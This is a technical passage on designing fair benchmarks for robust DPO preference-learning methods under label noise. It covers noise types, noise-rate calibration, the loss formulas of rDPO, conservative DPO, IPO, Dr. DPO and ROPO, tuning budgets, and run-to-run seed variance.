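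Treating a one-sided labeller's errors as uniform noise is reasonable when the labeller favours whichever response comes first, provided that the order is unrelated to the text. Nishimori and colleagues prove that randomly swapping the order of the responses turns the two error rates into a single average rate, $\pi\varepsilon_1 + (1-\pi)\varepsilon_2$, where $\pi$ is the share of pairs in which the first response was better. In their illustration, $\pi$ is 80%, $\varepsilon_1$ is 0 and $\varepsilon_2$ is 50%, so the average rate is 10%.

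A designer who wants to imitate an annotator who always picks GPT-4's response should use a feature-tied rule. If GPT-4 wrote the better response in 80% of pairs, the noise rate is 20%, but all the wrong labels fall on pairs where GPT-3.5 did better. Swapping the order of the responses removes this pattern from their positions but not from their text, so a model can still fit every label by learning to recognise GPT-4's style.

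Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much clustered flips mislead a linear model. They tested 12 combinations of number of pairs, number of features and preference strength, with 100 repetitions of each at every flip rate. When choosing which pairs to flip, they strongly favoured those with a high value of an irrelevant feature. Each extra standard deviation of that feature multiplied a pair's weight in the draw by $e^2$, or about 7.4. They then measured the angle between the learned preference direction and the true one.

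With skewed features, the direction learned by plain DPO was off by 16° at a flip rate of 10%, 24° at 20%, 37° at 30% and 58° at 40%. Training on the correct labels gave an error of 9°. The paper's method, which estimates a reliability weight for each pair, did slightly better than DPO up to 30%, but at 40% no method recovered the direction. If the features were spread evenly in all directions, an error of 58° would misorder about a third of all pairs.

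With normally distributed features, the same flipping rule did no more harm to the direction than random flips. In symmetric data, a wrong label on a pair with a high feature value pushes the model towards the feature as often as away from it, so the effects cancel. A length-biased judge's errors do not cancel, because they always favour the longer response. A benchmark for length bias should therefore use the rule with $b$ above, instead of only making flips more frequent where lengths are extreme.

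### Matching severity by noise rate

Comparing noise types is only meaningful if their severities match. Parameters such as $\gamma$ and $b$ can't be compared directly, so the noise rate is the natural common scale. Gao and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each training set and raised $\gamma$ or $\delta$ in steps of 0.01 until the share of wrong labels reached the target. Some of the resulting values are below.

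| Target noise rate | $\gamma$, summaries | $\delta$, summaries | $\gamma$, dialogue | $\delta$, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 2.90 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 40% | 3.90 | 6.50 | 2.45 | 4.00 |
| 45% | 8.00 | 13.00 | 4.95 | 8.75 |

A temperature of 1 corresponds to a noise rate of about 21% for summaries but about 29% for dialogue, because the two reward models use different scales. Readers therefore cannot tell how noisy a paper's labels were if it reports only the temperature.

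Anyone reusing these values should do a recount, even with a similar reward model. A logistic curve with temperature $\gamma$ and a normal curve with standard deviation $1.7\gamma$ are nearly identical. Two independent errors of size $\delta$ give the reward gap an error of $\sqrt2\,\delta$, so at equal noise rates $\delta$ should be about 1.2 times $\gamma$, but in the table it is about 1.7 times $\gamma$. Adding a single error to the gap, instead of one error to each response, would produce that ratio, and the code may have done this. With $\delta = 1.55$ for the summaries, the written formula would give roughly 25% noise instead of 20%.

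With 1,000 pairs and a target of 20%, chance alone can move the share of flipped labels by up to about 2.5 percentage points either way. Calibration is therefore more precise if the designer calculates each pair's flip probability over the whole training set and adjusts the parameter until the average hits the target. The designer then draws the flips and reports how many labels disagree with the true reward. Some noise rules also have a maximum error rate. Close-call flips cannot exceed 50% on average, and a judge who always picks the longer response is wrong only as often as the worse response is longer.

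### Equal noise rates can do unequal harm

After matching the rates, Gao and colleagues trained plain DPO five to ten times at each point and compared the three noise types. They found no significant difference and concluded that the noise rate matters but the type does not, although the experiment supports only a narrower conclusion.

First, it effectively compared only two noise types, because close-call flips and Gaussian reward error give almost the same flip probability at every reward gap once their noise rates match. For example, with the values calibrated for 20% noise in summaries and a single error added to the gap, a pair with a gap of 1 has a 25% chance of a wrong label under one rule and 26% under the other.

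Uniform flips do differ from these, but the difference should be largest at low noise, where the experiment was least sensitive because win rates against a weak opponent hardly move. Close-call errors fall on pairs with small reward gaps. If the gaps are normally distributed, close-call errors at a noise rate of $e$ reverse about $\sin^2(\pi e/2)$ of the total reward gap, compared with a share of $e$ for uniform flips. At 20% noise, they reverse less than 10% of the total, so they do under half the harm of uniform flips by this measure. At 40%, they reverse 35%, and the two types are nearly equal.

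The number of runs also limits the conclusion. If win rates have a standard deviation of two points between runs, five runs of each noise type give a 95% interval of about three points either side of the measured difference, so a real difference of two points could easily go unnoticed. To show that two types are equivalent, the experimenters would have to state the largest difference they would tolerate, in either direction, and show that the whole interval lies within those limits.

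Most importantly, none of the three noise types was tied to an irrelevant feature. Uniform flips ignore the pair, and the other two rules depend only on the reward gap. All three keep each pair's flip probability at or below one half, so the majority label stays correct for every pair. The result therefore doesn't cover length bias or bias toward a particular source. In *Learning Where It Matters*, DPO and Dr. DPO swapped ranks between random and length-dependent flips, which suggests that such features can matter a great deal.

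Noise type can also change how much a robust method helps, even when each type harms plain DPO equally. Gao and colleagues report that filtering out low-confidence pairs helped only with certain types of noise. Zhu and colleagues compared uniform and close-call flips at a stated level of 40%, using Anthropic's dialogue data. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's response to the starting model's.

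| Method | Win rate, uniform flips | Win rate, close-call flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| rDPO | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.8% | 58.5% |
| PORT | 65.9% | 62.5% |

Plain DPO scored the same under both noise types. All seven robust or filtering methods in the full comparison gained about three points less over DPO when the flipped pairs were close calls, and their order stayed the same. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each win rate comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five points. The seven smaller gains are also not independent findings, since they share the same prompts and DPO baseline. The description of the experiment omits the temperature and the number of flipped labels, so the two noise types may not match in severity.

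There are good theoretical reasons to expect such a result, though. Close-call flips follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which DPO's loss already assumes, so a robust method has less to correct. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, reweighting does not help when the judge is exactly as unsure as the model.

Wrong labels on close pairs are also nearly impossible to identify. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows the true reward exactly and must guess whether a label is flipped, when a flip is as likely as not beforehand. The best possible guess is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{g})$, which is 50% for a reward gap of 0, 27% for a gap of 1 and 3% for a gap of 3.5. They also tested flipping labels only on clear-cut pairs, as a careless click might. With a minimum gap of 3.5, their method flagged 95% of the wrong labels and under 1% of the correct ones. With a minimum gap of 1.5, it flagged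 only 70% of the wrong labels. A benchmark with only clear-cut flips would make error-detection methods look better than they would with ordinary human disagreement.

### Errors already in the data

As the HH-RLHF example showed, added flips correct some existing errors, so the two noise rates do not simply add up. With an existing noise rate $a$ and independent flips at rate $e$, the total is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e$$

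If 25% of the labels are already wrong and 20% of all labels are then flipped, 35% therefore end up wrong. The signal factors multiply to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the test needs about 11 times as much data as it would with error-free labels. This assumes that the new flips are independent of the old errors. If the flips and the errors both fall mainly on close pairs, more of the flips undo old errors and the total is lower.

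### A severity grid that includes zero

Every noise test should include a setting with no added errors, because robust methods can do harm when there is nothing to correct. In Luo's simulations, error is the distance between the learned and true reward weights, relative to the size of the true weights. On clean labels, plain DPO had an error of 0.16 and rDPO had 0.45. With 10% random flips, DPO's error was 0.36 and rDPO's was 0.22, so a test that started at 10% would not have shown the reversal. The severity test by Zhu and colleagues starts at 20%, so it doesn't show whether their method does harm on clean labels.

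The zero setting can also show that a method has an advantage unrelated to the added noise. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with random flips, three times per setting, and compared each model's text with that of DPO trained on the unflipped labels. DPO's win rate fell from 50% without flips to 46%, 42% and 35% as the flip rate rose to 30%. Their own method won 53% without flips and 53 to 55% with them, and PLC-DPO won about 54% throughout. Both methods were therefore ahead of DPO before any labels were flipped. They may correct errors already in UltraFeedback, or they may simply train this model better. The added flips widened the gap because DPO lost ground and the other two did not.

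For most benchmarks, noise rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% are a sensible grid. Difficulty does not rise evenly across these rates, so adding 35 and 45% helps a designer find where methods collapse. When the original labels are clean, a single run with 50% uniform flips is also a useful check. At that rate, the training labels contain no information about the true reward, so a method that consistently beats its starting model on balanced test pairs must be getting information from elsewhere, such as clean validation labels.

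The first three types to include are uniform, close-call and feature-tied flips. Gaussian reward error adds little once close-call flips are included, and worst-case flips are worth the extra work when the benchmark is meant to test resistance to attack. Three types at four non-zero rates, plus one shared noise-free setting, make 13 settings for each method. Each noisy setting should use only one type, as both Gao and Lee did, so that a change in the ranking of methods can be traced to its cause. Real data usually mix several types, so a final setting that combines close-call and feature-tied flips can test whether the ranking still holds.

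## Giving every method a fair test

Comparing the scores of methods trained on the same labels and noise settings can still be unfair if the added noise is exactly the kind that one method assumes, or if the designer tuned one method more carefully than the others.

### What each method assumes about wrong labels

| Method | Labels it treats as doubtful | What it changes | Extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|
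| Plain DPO | none in particular | nothing | none |
| Conservative DPO | all, equally | mixes in the loss for the reversed label | noise rate $e$ |
| rDPO | all, equally | subtracts the expected effect of flips | noise rate $e$ |
| IPO | none in particular | aims for a fixed margin | none |
| Dr. DPO | those with a high loss | gives them less weight | strength $\beta'$ |
| ROPO | those the model firmly contradicts | gives them less weight, then replaces some | strength $\alpha$, share removed |

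Conservative DPO assumes that every label has the same chance $e$ of being wrong, and smooths the labels accordingly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-e)\,L(y_w,y_l) + e\,L(y_l,y_w)$$

Here $L(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the label as given, and $L(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss the pair would have if its label were reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, make the same assumption but subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their method is rDPO:

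$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w,y_l) - e\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

At $e = 0$ both formulas reduce to plain DPO.

In the earlier pair, a margin of 2 in favour of the better response gives a DPO loss of 0.13 with a correct label and 2.13 with a flipped one. If 20% of labels are wrong, the loss for this pair with a correct label is 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 2.13 = 0.53 under conservative DPO and (0.8 × 0.13 − 0.2 × 2.13) / 0.6 = −0.54 under rDPO.

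| Method | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Average at 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.77 |
| rDPO | −0.54 | 2.79 | 0.13 |

The average rDPO loss on noisy labels equals the plain DPO loss on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this for any margin and any flip rate below one half.

Conservative DPO makes the model less confident but does not remove the effect of the flips. With 20% flips, plain DPO on average stops widening the margin at 1.39, where the model assigns an 80% probability to the better response being preferred. Conservative DPO stops at 0.75 because it allows for label errors on top of the flips already in the data. Both margins still favour the better response, so with unlimited data all three methods would rank this pair correctly. If a benchmark uses uniform flips and scores clean preference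 accuracy, any lead for rDPO must come from how the methods learn from limited data.

### Why rDPO becomes unstable near one half

The rDPO average is correct at every noise rate, but the two values behind it move far apart as $e$ rises. For the same pair:

| Noise rate | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.5 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 40% | −3.9 | 6.1 | 0.13 |
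| 45% | −8.9 | 11.1 | 0.13 |
| 49% | −48.9 | 51.1 | 0.13 |

At 45%, the average over 1,000 such pairs has a standard error of about 0.3, more than twice the value it should estimate. Dropping the divisor $1-2e$ shrinks the individual values and their average in the same proportion, so the relative error stays the same. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error accordingly grows with $1/(1-2e)$.

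Repeated passes over the same data cause another problem. DPO's update weight lies between 0 and 1, and Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO adds a constant $e/(1-2e)$ to it. This constant is 0.33 at 20% noise and 4.5 at 45%. The total weight therefore never falls to zero, and the loss keeps dropping as the model fits every given label more strongly, including the flipped ones. rDPO's guarantee holds on average over many random flips, so it offers little protection once a model starts to memorise one fixed set of labels.

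### IPO, Dr. DPO and ROPO

IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, $(m - \tfrac12)^2$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the labelled winner. The loss is lowest when the margin is one half, so training reduces the margin if it goes above that. People include IPO in noise tests because a fixed target limits overconfidence, although it was not designed for label noise.

Dr. DPO averages $\exp(-L/\beta')$ over the pairs instead of averaging the loss $L$, and takes the negative logarithm of the result. Pairs with a high loss therefore have little influence on training. A smaller $\beta'$ makes this effect stronger.

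*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines three changes. It adds a term to the DPO loss that reduces the weight of a pair when the model strongly disagrees with its label. It also removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes three new responses to the prompt of each removed pair. Each new response counts as worse than the original ones, and the resulting pair with the lowest loss goes back into the training set.

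The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the given label at three margins. Only the pattern within a row matters, because the learning rate can compensate for differences in overall size. A negative number means training reduces the margin.

| Method | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO, $e$ = 20% | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
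| rDPO, $e$ = 20% | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| IPO | 5.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'$ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| ROPO, $\alpha$ = 14 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Only Dr. DPO and ROPO update the model less on a pair it ranks opposite to the label than on a pair whose responses it scores about equally. This helps when the label is wrong, but it slows learning from correct labels on difficult pairs. It also makes any systematic error the model has already learned harder to correct.

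Because ROPO changes the data as well as the loss, a benchmark should test its parts separately. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40% of the preference labels flipped, Liang and colleagues measured a win rate of 82.7% for plain DPO, 86.3% for their loss alone, 88.1% after adding filtering, and 87.7% after also adding the new responses. In these figures the loss adds twice as much as filtering, although they call filtering the most effective part.

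### When the noise fits the method

Uniform flips are exactly the kind of noise rDPO assumes. Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, flipped 40% of the remaining labels at random and trained GPT-2 Large for 1,000 steps. The average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO. With clean labels, plain DPO also reached 0.99.

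This is good evidence that the correction can work when its assumption holds. It is much weaker evidence about human errors, and it doesn't show how much the scores would change if the experimenters retrained the models. The "± 0.32" next to DPO's average is about the spread one would expect among individual reviews that each score either 0 or 1.

Giving rDPO the true flip rate is a further advantage, because a team with real data has to estimate that rate. Even with the true rate, rDPO doesn't always beat plain DPO. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the exact share of labels they had flipped and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two public datasets. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO won 79.7% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogue data and plain DPO won 79.6%. On UltraFeedback, rDPO won 55.2% and plain DPO won 55.5%.

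One possible reason for the tie is that the datasets already contained errors. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, rDPO with the correct rate of added flips removes the effect of the added flips on average but leaves the original 25%. In theory that would still be an improvement on plain DPO, so it can't be the whole explanation. It is also unclear what the experiment tested, because the appendix prints the rDPO loss with a wrong sign, which adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. If the code had the same mistake, the method tested was conservative DPO with a larger loss, and the tie is weak evidence about rDPO.

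### Testing a deliberately wrong rate

A benchmark can measure how much a method depends on the true rate by giving it a wrong one. If the true rate is $e$ and the experimenter sets rDPO to $\hat e$, the average loss becomes

$$\frac{1-e-\hat e}{1-2\hat e}\,L_{\text{correct}} + \frac{e-\hat e}{1-2\hat e}\,L_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $L_{\text{correct}}$ is the DPO loss with the correct label and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ the loss with the wrong one. For a true rate of 20%, the weights are:

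| Rate given to rDPO | Weight on correct label | Weight on reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

An assumed noise rate that is too low leaves some noise uncorrected, but less than plain DPO does. A rate that is too high makes rDPO overcorrect, so even on average it rewards larger margins without limit. Guessing 40% is much worse than guessing 0%. Overcorrection may explain why rDPO did worse than DPO on clean labels in the simulations by Luo and colleagues. The two methods are identical when $\hat e = 0$, so their rDPO must have assumed noise that was not there.

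The deliberate error in the noise rate should be about as large as the error a team could expect when estimating it. If a team rechecks 200 random labels and finds 20% wrong, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 14% to 26%. It is therefore reasonable to train rDPO with the true rate, with rates five and ten points too low and too high, and with a rate estimated from 200 rechecked labels, and to report each case in a separate row. If rDPO leads only when given the true rate, its advantage depends on information that users won't have.

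Clustered errors are harder to correct for because no single error rate fits every topic. In the earlier example, 80% of the labels on one topic are wrong, but only 20% of all labels are. Even if a team estimates the overall rate perfectly, rDPO's formula gives the correct label on that topic a weight of 0 and the reversed label a weight of 1, as if the reversed labels were perfectly clean. Plain DPO would at least give the correct label a weight of 0.2.

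The same idea applies to other settings that depend on the noise. For example, ROPO removes a fixed 20% of pairs, so the benchmark should also test it on data with no errors and on data with 40% errors.

### When the wrong labels come from another model

*DeDPO*, the study of image generators, used human labels for 1,250 pairs of images and a vision-language model's labels for another 3,750. The table below compares training on these labels with training on human labels after 20% were flipped uniformly at random, which gives about the same error rate. The scores are PickScores, automatic estimates of how much people would like the images.

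| Method | Vision-language model's labels | 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| Conservative DPO | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| IPO | 21.52 | 21.51 |
| Dr. DPO | 21.63 | 21.66 |
| DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.72 |

Plain DPO came last when labels were flipped at random, as the designers of robust methods would predict, but it beat all three robust baselines when a vision-language model supplied the labels. The baselines' scores hardly differed between the two tests, so the ranking changed almost entirely because plain DPO did much better with the model's errors than with random ones. This may be because the model mostly errs on close pairs, while random flips also reverse obvious ones.

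The gaps are small but larger than the variation from generating new images. Over 15 test runs with different seeds, *DeDPO* reports standard deviations of about 0.01 for its own method and the steadiest DPO version. Those runs do not measure how much the scores would vary if the models were retrained. The comparison also omits rDPO and covers only one small image generator, so it does not support a general ranking.

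The highest score belongs to the study's own method, which had an advantage in information. It computes the loss on the machine labels for all pairs, then corrects it using the pairs that also have human labels:

$$\text{loss on all machine labels} + \big(\text{loss on human labels} - \text{loss on machine labels for the same pairs}\big)$$

Each part is an average over its pairs. The difference in brackets estimates how much the machine's errors distort the loss. The baselines could not make this correction because they had no information about which labels were human. The result supports using trusted labels this way, but it doesn't show that the loss itself is robust to unknown errors.

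A benchmark with a trusted subset should also include plain DPO trained on that subset alone. Here it scored 21.76, slightly higher than any of the four baselines that added the machine's 3,750 labels, so the extra labels apparently hurt those four methods.

### What to hold equal

Every method in a comparison should have the same:

- starting model and reference model, where the method uses one
- training pairs, with the same labels flipped
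- number of training steps and batch size
- number of tuning trials
- rule for choosing the final checkpoint

The checkpoint rule can change a result considerably. On Reddit summaries with 20% flips, Liang and colleagues report a win rate of 56.8% for plain DPO and 77.8% for ROPO, both with the Mistral model. Their results by epoch (one complete pass over the data) show that the DPO figure comes from the first epoch and the ROPO figure from the third. The reported gap is 21 points, but it would be 12 if both methods stopped after one epoch and 29 if both stopped after three. Letting each method stop when it does well is defensible, but only if the experimenters could have picked those epochs without looking at the test scores.

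Borrowed results make it hard to compare methods under equal conditions. For the Mistral model on UltraFeedback without added flips, Liang and colleagues took DPO's score of 90.6% from a model another team had published. The comparison with their own runs may therefore partly reflect different training choices.

Most of these losses include the setting $\beta$, but the same value affects them differently. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target difference between the two responses' $s_\theta$ values is 5. The target for conservative DPO with $e$ = 20% is about 14 on clean labels, and plain DPO has no upper limit if the labels always agree. Nishimori and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and the same learning rate for every method, which can suit one loss much better than another. Each method needs its own search over these settings. The paper should also report the total computing time for each method,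 because ROPO has to generate new responses and so needs more computing for the same number of steps.

The code must also compute the intended loss, which can be checked with the worked pair above. At a margin of 2 and $e$ = 20%, conservative DPO should return 0.53 and rDPO −0.54. Nishimori and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both print the conservative DPO loss with its two weights swapped, so that the reversed label gets most of the weight. Nishimori and colleagues' code was probably right. With no added noise, the printed formula would have trained the model entirely on reversed labels, yet conservative DPO scored 84.3% on the dialogue data, almost the same as DPO's 84.5%. Liang and colleagues' scores don't show whether the error was also in their code.

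### Defaults, equal budgets or full tuning

An experimenter can choose the settings in several ways, and each answers a different question.

Testing each method with its published defaults shows how well it works without tuning, which is useful because many people use methods this way. But the defaults may have been chosen for a larger model or another dataset, and a method can lose simply because its defaults don't suit the benchmark.

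Giving every method the same tuning budget shows which one a team should choose if it can run only, say, ten trials. The experimenter tries ten combinations of settings for each method and picks the best by the same rule. For plain DPO, all ten can be used to tune the learning rate and $\beta$, while for rDPO they must also cover $e$. This is fair because rDPO's users would face the same extra work. Any search over $e$ should include zero, so that rDPO can fall back on plain DPO when there is nothing to correct.

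Full tuning means searching until more trials stop helping. It shows the best each method can do, which is mainly of scientific interest. It also requires far more runs and may make a method with many settings look better than it would in normal use.

Published comparisons often mix these approaches. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of $e$ for rDPO on human dialogue data with an unknown noise rate, and chose 10% based on accuracy on part of the test set. They ran conservative DPO once, also at 10%. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. But conservative DPO uses $e$ differently, so the best value for rDPO may not be the best for conservative DPO, and its last place is weak evidence against it.

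Liang and colleagues came closer to treating the methods equally. For every method, they searched five learning rates and two values of $\beta$ on data without added flips, then kept the chosen settings at 20% and 40% noise. For rDPO and conservative DPO, they searched $e$ again at each noise rate. ROPO had two more settings with three values each, so a full search would have covered 90 combinations, compared with ten for plain DPO. Tuning on the original labels may also have hurt DPO, which might need a larger $\beta$ or a lower learning rate when the labels are noisy.

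For most benchmarks, equal budgets are the best main comparison because they match the decision a team has to make. The defaults are also worth adding, since they require running only one more setting per method. Ideally, the experimenter tunes at every noise setting. If that takes too much compute, tuning at one moderate noise level, such as 20% uniform flips, is acceptable as long as the paper states it and all methods use the same one.

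### Separate seeds for tuning and reporting

The best score from several trials is usually partly due to luck. Suppose ten settings of a method are equally good, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about three points above the method's true mean. If the experimenter compares that score with a single run of plain DPO, the new method will appear about three points better on average, even when the two methods are equally good. Giving both methods ten trials removes most of this bias from the comparison, but both scores are still too high.

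Tuning and reported results should use different seeds. For example, the experimenter can tune with seeds 1 to 3, fix the settings, and then train every method again with seeds 11 to 15. Only the new runs count towards the reported mean. They should also use newly flipped labels, because a setting can suit one particular set of errors by chance. If the experimenter used the test pairs at all during tuning, the final scores need new test pairs as well.

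Ten tuning runs and five reporting runs make 15 runs per method at each noise setting. Testing five methods on the full grid of 13 settings would take 975 runs, or about $2,900 at the $3 a run that Li paid. Tuning each method at only one noise setting would reduce this to 375 runs and about $1,100. If that is still too expensive, testing fewer methods is better than reporting results from the tuning runs.

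## What a random seed changes and how much results move

Repeating an experiment with five seeds measures only the variation that those seeds cause. In one paper, a new seed may change which labels are flipped, while in another it may change only the order of the training pairs. The standard deviations in the two papers then measure different sources of variation, even if both papers report "the mean over five runs".

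### The random choices in one experiment

| Random choice | Claim that requires varying it |
|---|---|
| Training prompts and response pairs | The result holds for new training data from the same source |
| Labels to flip | The result holds for this noise type and rate in general |
| Starting values of new weights | The result holds when someone retrains the model |
| Order of the training data | The result holds when someone retrains the model |
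| Test prompts and pairs | The result holds for new test questions from the same source |
| Text that the trained model samples | The score describes the model's typical answers |
| Verdicts of a language-model judge | The win rate holds when the judge repeats its work |

The effect of drawing a new set of flips depends partly on dataset size. At a target of 20%, chance can move the actual noise rate by about 2.5 points in a dataset of 1,000 pairs, but by only about 0.3 points in one of 60,000, roughly the size of UltraFeedback. Flipping an exact number of labels removes this variation, but each new draw still flips the labels of different pairs.

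A random seed affects the starting weights only when the method adds new ones. Full fine-tuning with DPO adjusts the weights of an existing model, so the training seed may change only the data order. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less memory, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, half of which start at random values. The other half start at zero, so the model's first answers are the same under every seed, but the random values affect the direction of the early updates.

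A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same two answers if it samples its response. Replacing the judge is a larger change than rerunning it, as an example in *PLC-DPO* shows. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 80 Vicuna questions, ROPO won 72% of comparisons with DPO under the main judge and 55% under Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's own method won 77% under the main judge and 61% under Claude. The two methods kept their order, but their win rates fell by about 16 points, which repeated runs of the main judge would not have revealed.

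Each source of randomness should have its own seed. If one random number generator controls everything in a run, the extra numbers ROPO draws when the model generates new responses shift every later draw. ROPO and plain DPO may then train on the pairs in different orders, even though both runs started with seed 42. Separate seeds for label flips, data order, starting weights and text sampling prevent this and let the experimenter vary one source while holding the others fixed.

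### What papers mean by "five runs"

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests FA-DPO, a method that estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. The paper reports accuracy as the mean of five runs, each using 1,000 random pairs from the test set. Its UltraFeedback test set has only about 1,400 pairs, so two draws share about 714 on average.

A reader learns very little here from redrawing the test pairs. For a model that ranks 70% of the 1,400 pairs correctly, accuracy on 1,000 of them varies with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Scoring all 1,400 pairs once would remove that variation and take less work than five draws. Neither procedure measures how much accuracy would change if the experimenters retrained the model.

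The number of runs is also uncertain. The average of five accuracies, each measured on exactly 1,000 pairs, must be a multiple of 0.02 percentage points. Xu and colleagues report 48 accuracies for a 1-billion-parameter model trained with added flips, and 35 of them, such as 61.77%, are not multiples of 0.02. But 46 of the 48 match a rounded average of three accuracies, and only about 14 would match by chance. Most of these figures therefore probably come from three runs.

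The results don't include variation from retraining, which matters only for comparisons where the scores are close. With 40% of preferences flipped on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO leads the next method by 16.7 points, far more than retraining usually changes a score. With 10% flipped, it leads by 1.3 points, and retraining both methods could plausibly reverse their order.

Their flips also depend on the random starting weights of a formula that scores each pair on features such as response length. They adjust these weights until the planned share of pairs scores above 0.8, then flip those pairs. A new seed can therefore change the noise rule itself, for example by making it target long responses instead of short ones. If they drew a new rule for each noise rate, this could explain why FA-DPO scored higher at 30% flips (71.0%) than at 10% (67.2%), though ordinary retraining variation could also have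 contributed.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes its seeds less specifically. It proposes RePO, which treats a preference as a judgement about how far each response falls short of the best alternative. A chart compares a simplified version of RePO with DPO on five mathematics tests, using models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. The caption gives the mean and one standard deviation over "five random seeds", which could mean five trainings of each model or five rounds of answers from a model trained once.

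A paper that only resamples answers can support a claim about the particular models it trained, but it needs new training runs to support a claim about the methods. Suppose a model always gives the same result on three quarters of the problems and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. The standard deviation of its score from resampling would be about 4 points on a 40-problem test such as AMC23, and about 0.7 points on GSM8K, the set of 1,319 school mathematics problems that Li used. Averaging over five rounds of answers cuts these figures by more than half, but does not reduce the effect of chance in a single training run.

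### How far scores move when someone retrains the model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured the seed's effect directly in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out its reasoning in Greek, then repeated the training twice with identical data and settings. The seed changed only LoRA's starting values and the data order. The test questions stayed the same, and the model always chose its most probable next word, so sampling added no variation. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

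The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. Before this test, they had in effect assumed that a second training run would give the same score. The error margin that papers usually quote, about 3.4 points either way for a 1,000-question test, covers only chance in the choice of questions, not variation between training runs.

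The low score came largely from two problems. In that run, the model left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Its score on logic questions was 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0. Other measurements barely moved. The reasoning was in Greek in all three runs, and its typical length was between 132 and 152 words. Experimenters therefore need to measure the spread separately for each score they plan to report. The 7.7 points should not serve as a general error margin for DPO, because these runs used supervised training on example answers and three runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

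Separately from the 20-variant comparison, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with each of five preference methods and tested it on GSM8K. One of the methods, KTO, learns from single responses marked good or bad. The last column gives the score before Li fixed a bug in the training program.

| Method | Scores of the three runs | Standard deviation | Score before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
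| IPO | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 0.27 | 52.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 0.72 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 0.75 | 51.2 |
| KTO | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 2.17 | 51.7 |
| SimPO | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 2.18 | 43.4 |

Li reports smaller standard deviations, from 0.22 to 1.78 points, because Li's formula divides by the number of runs. The usual sample formula divides by one less than that, to correct for the runs lying closer to their own mean than to the true mean. With three runs, the usual formula gives standard deviations 22% larger than Li's.

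These spreads are large enough to affect decisions. A single KTO run could have beaten a DPO run by five points or lost to it by half a point, depending on which of these runs were compared. The spread may also change with model size. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%, although two runs are far too few to establish a trend.

### When different seeds produce the same run

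Before the repair, Li's DPO model scored exactly 51.18% under seeds 42, 123 and 456 because all three runs shuffled the training data the same way. DistributedSampler, the PyTorch component that shuffles the data and divides it among processors, has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and Li's program didn't change it. Full fine-tuning added no new weights for the seed to initialize, so the runs were identical.

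Three identical scores have a standard deviation of zero, which can make a method look very stable. Here the repeated score was 1.6 points above the best of the three later runs. The fault also distorted comparisons between methods. KTO led DPO by 0.5 points before the repair and by an average of 2.1 points after it.

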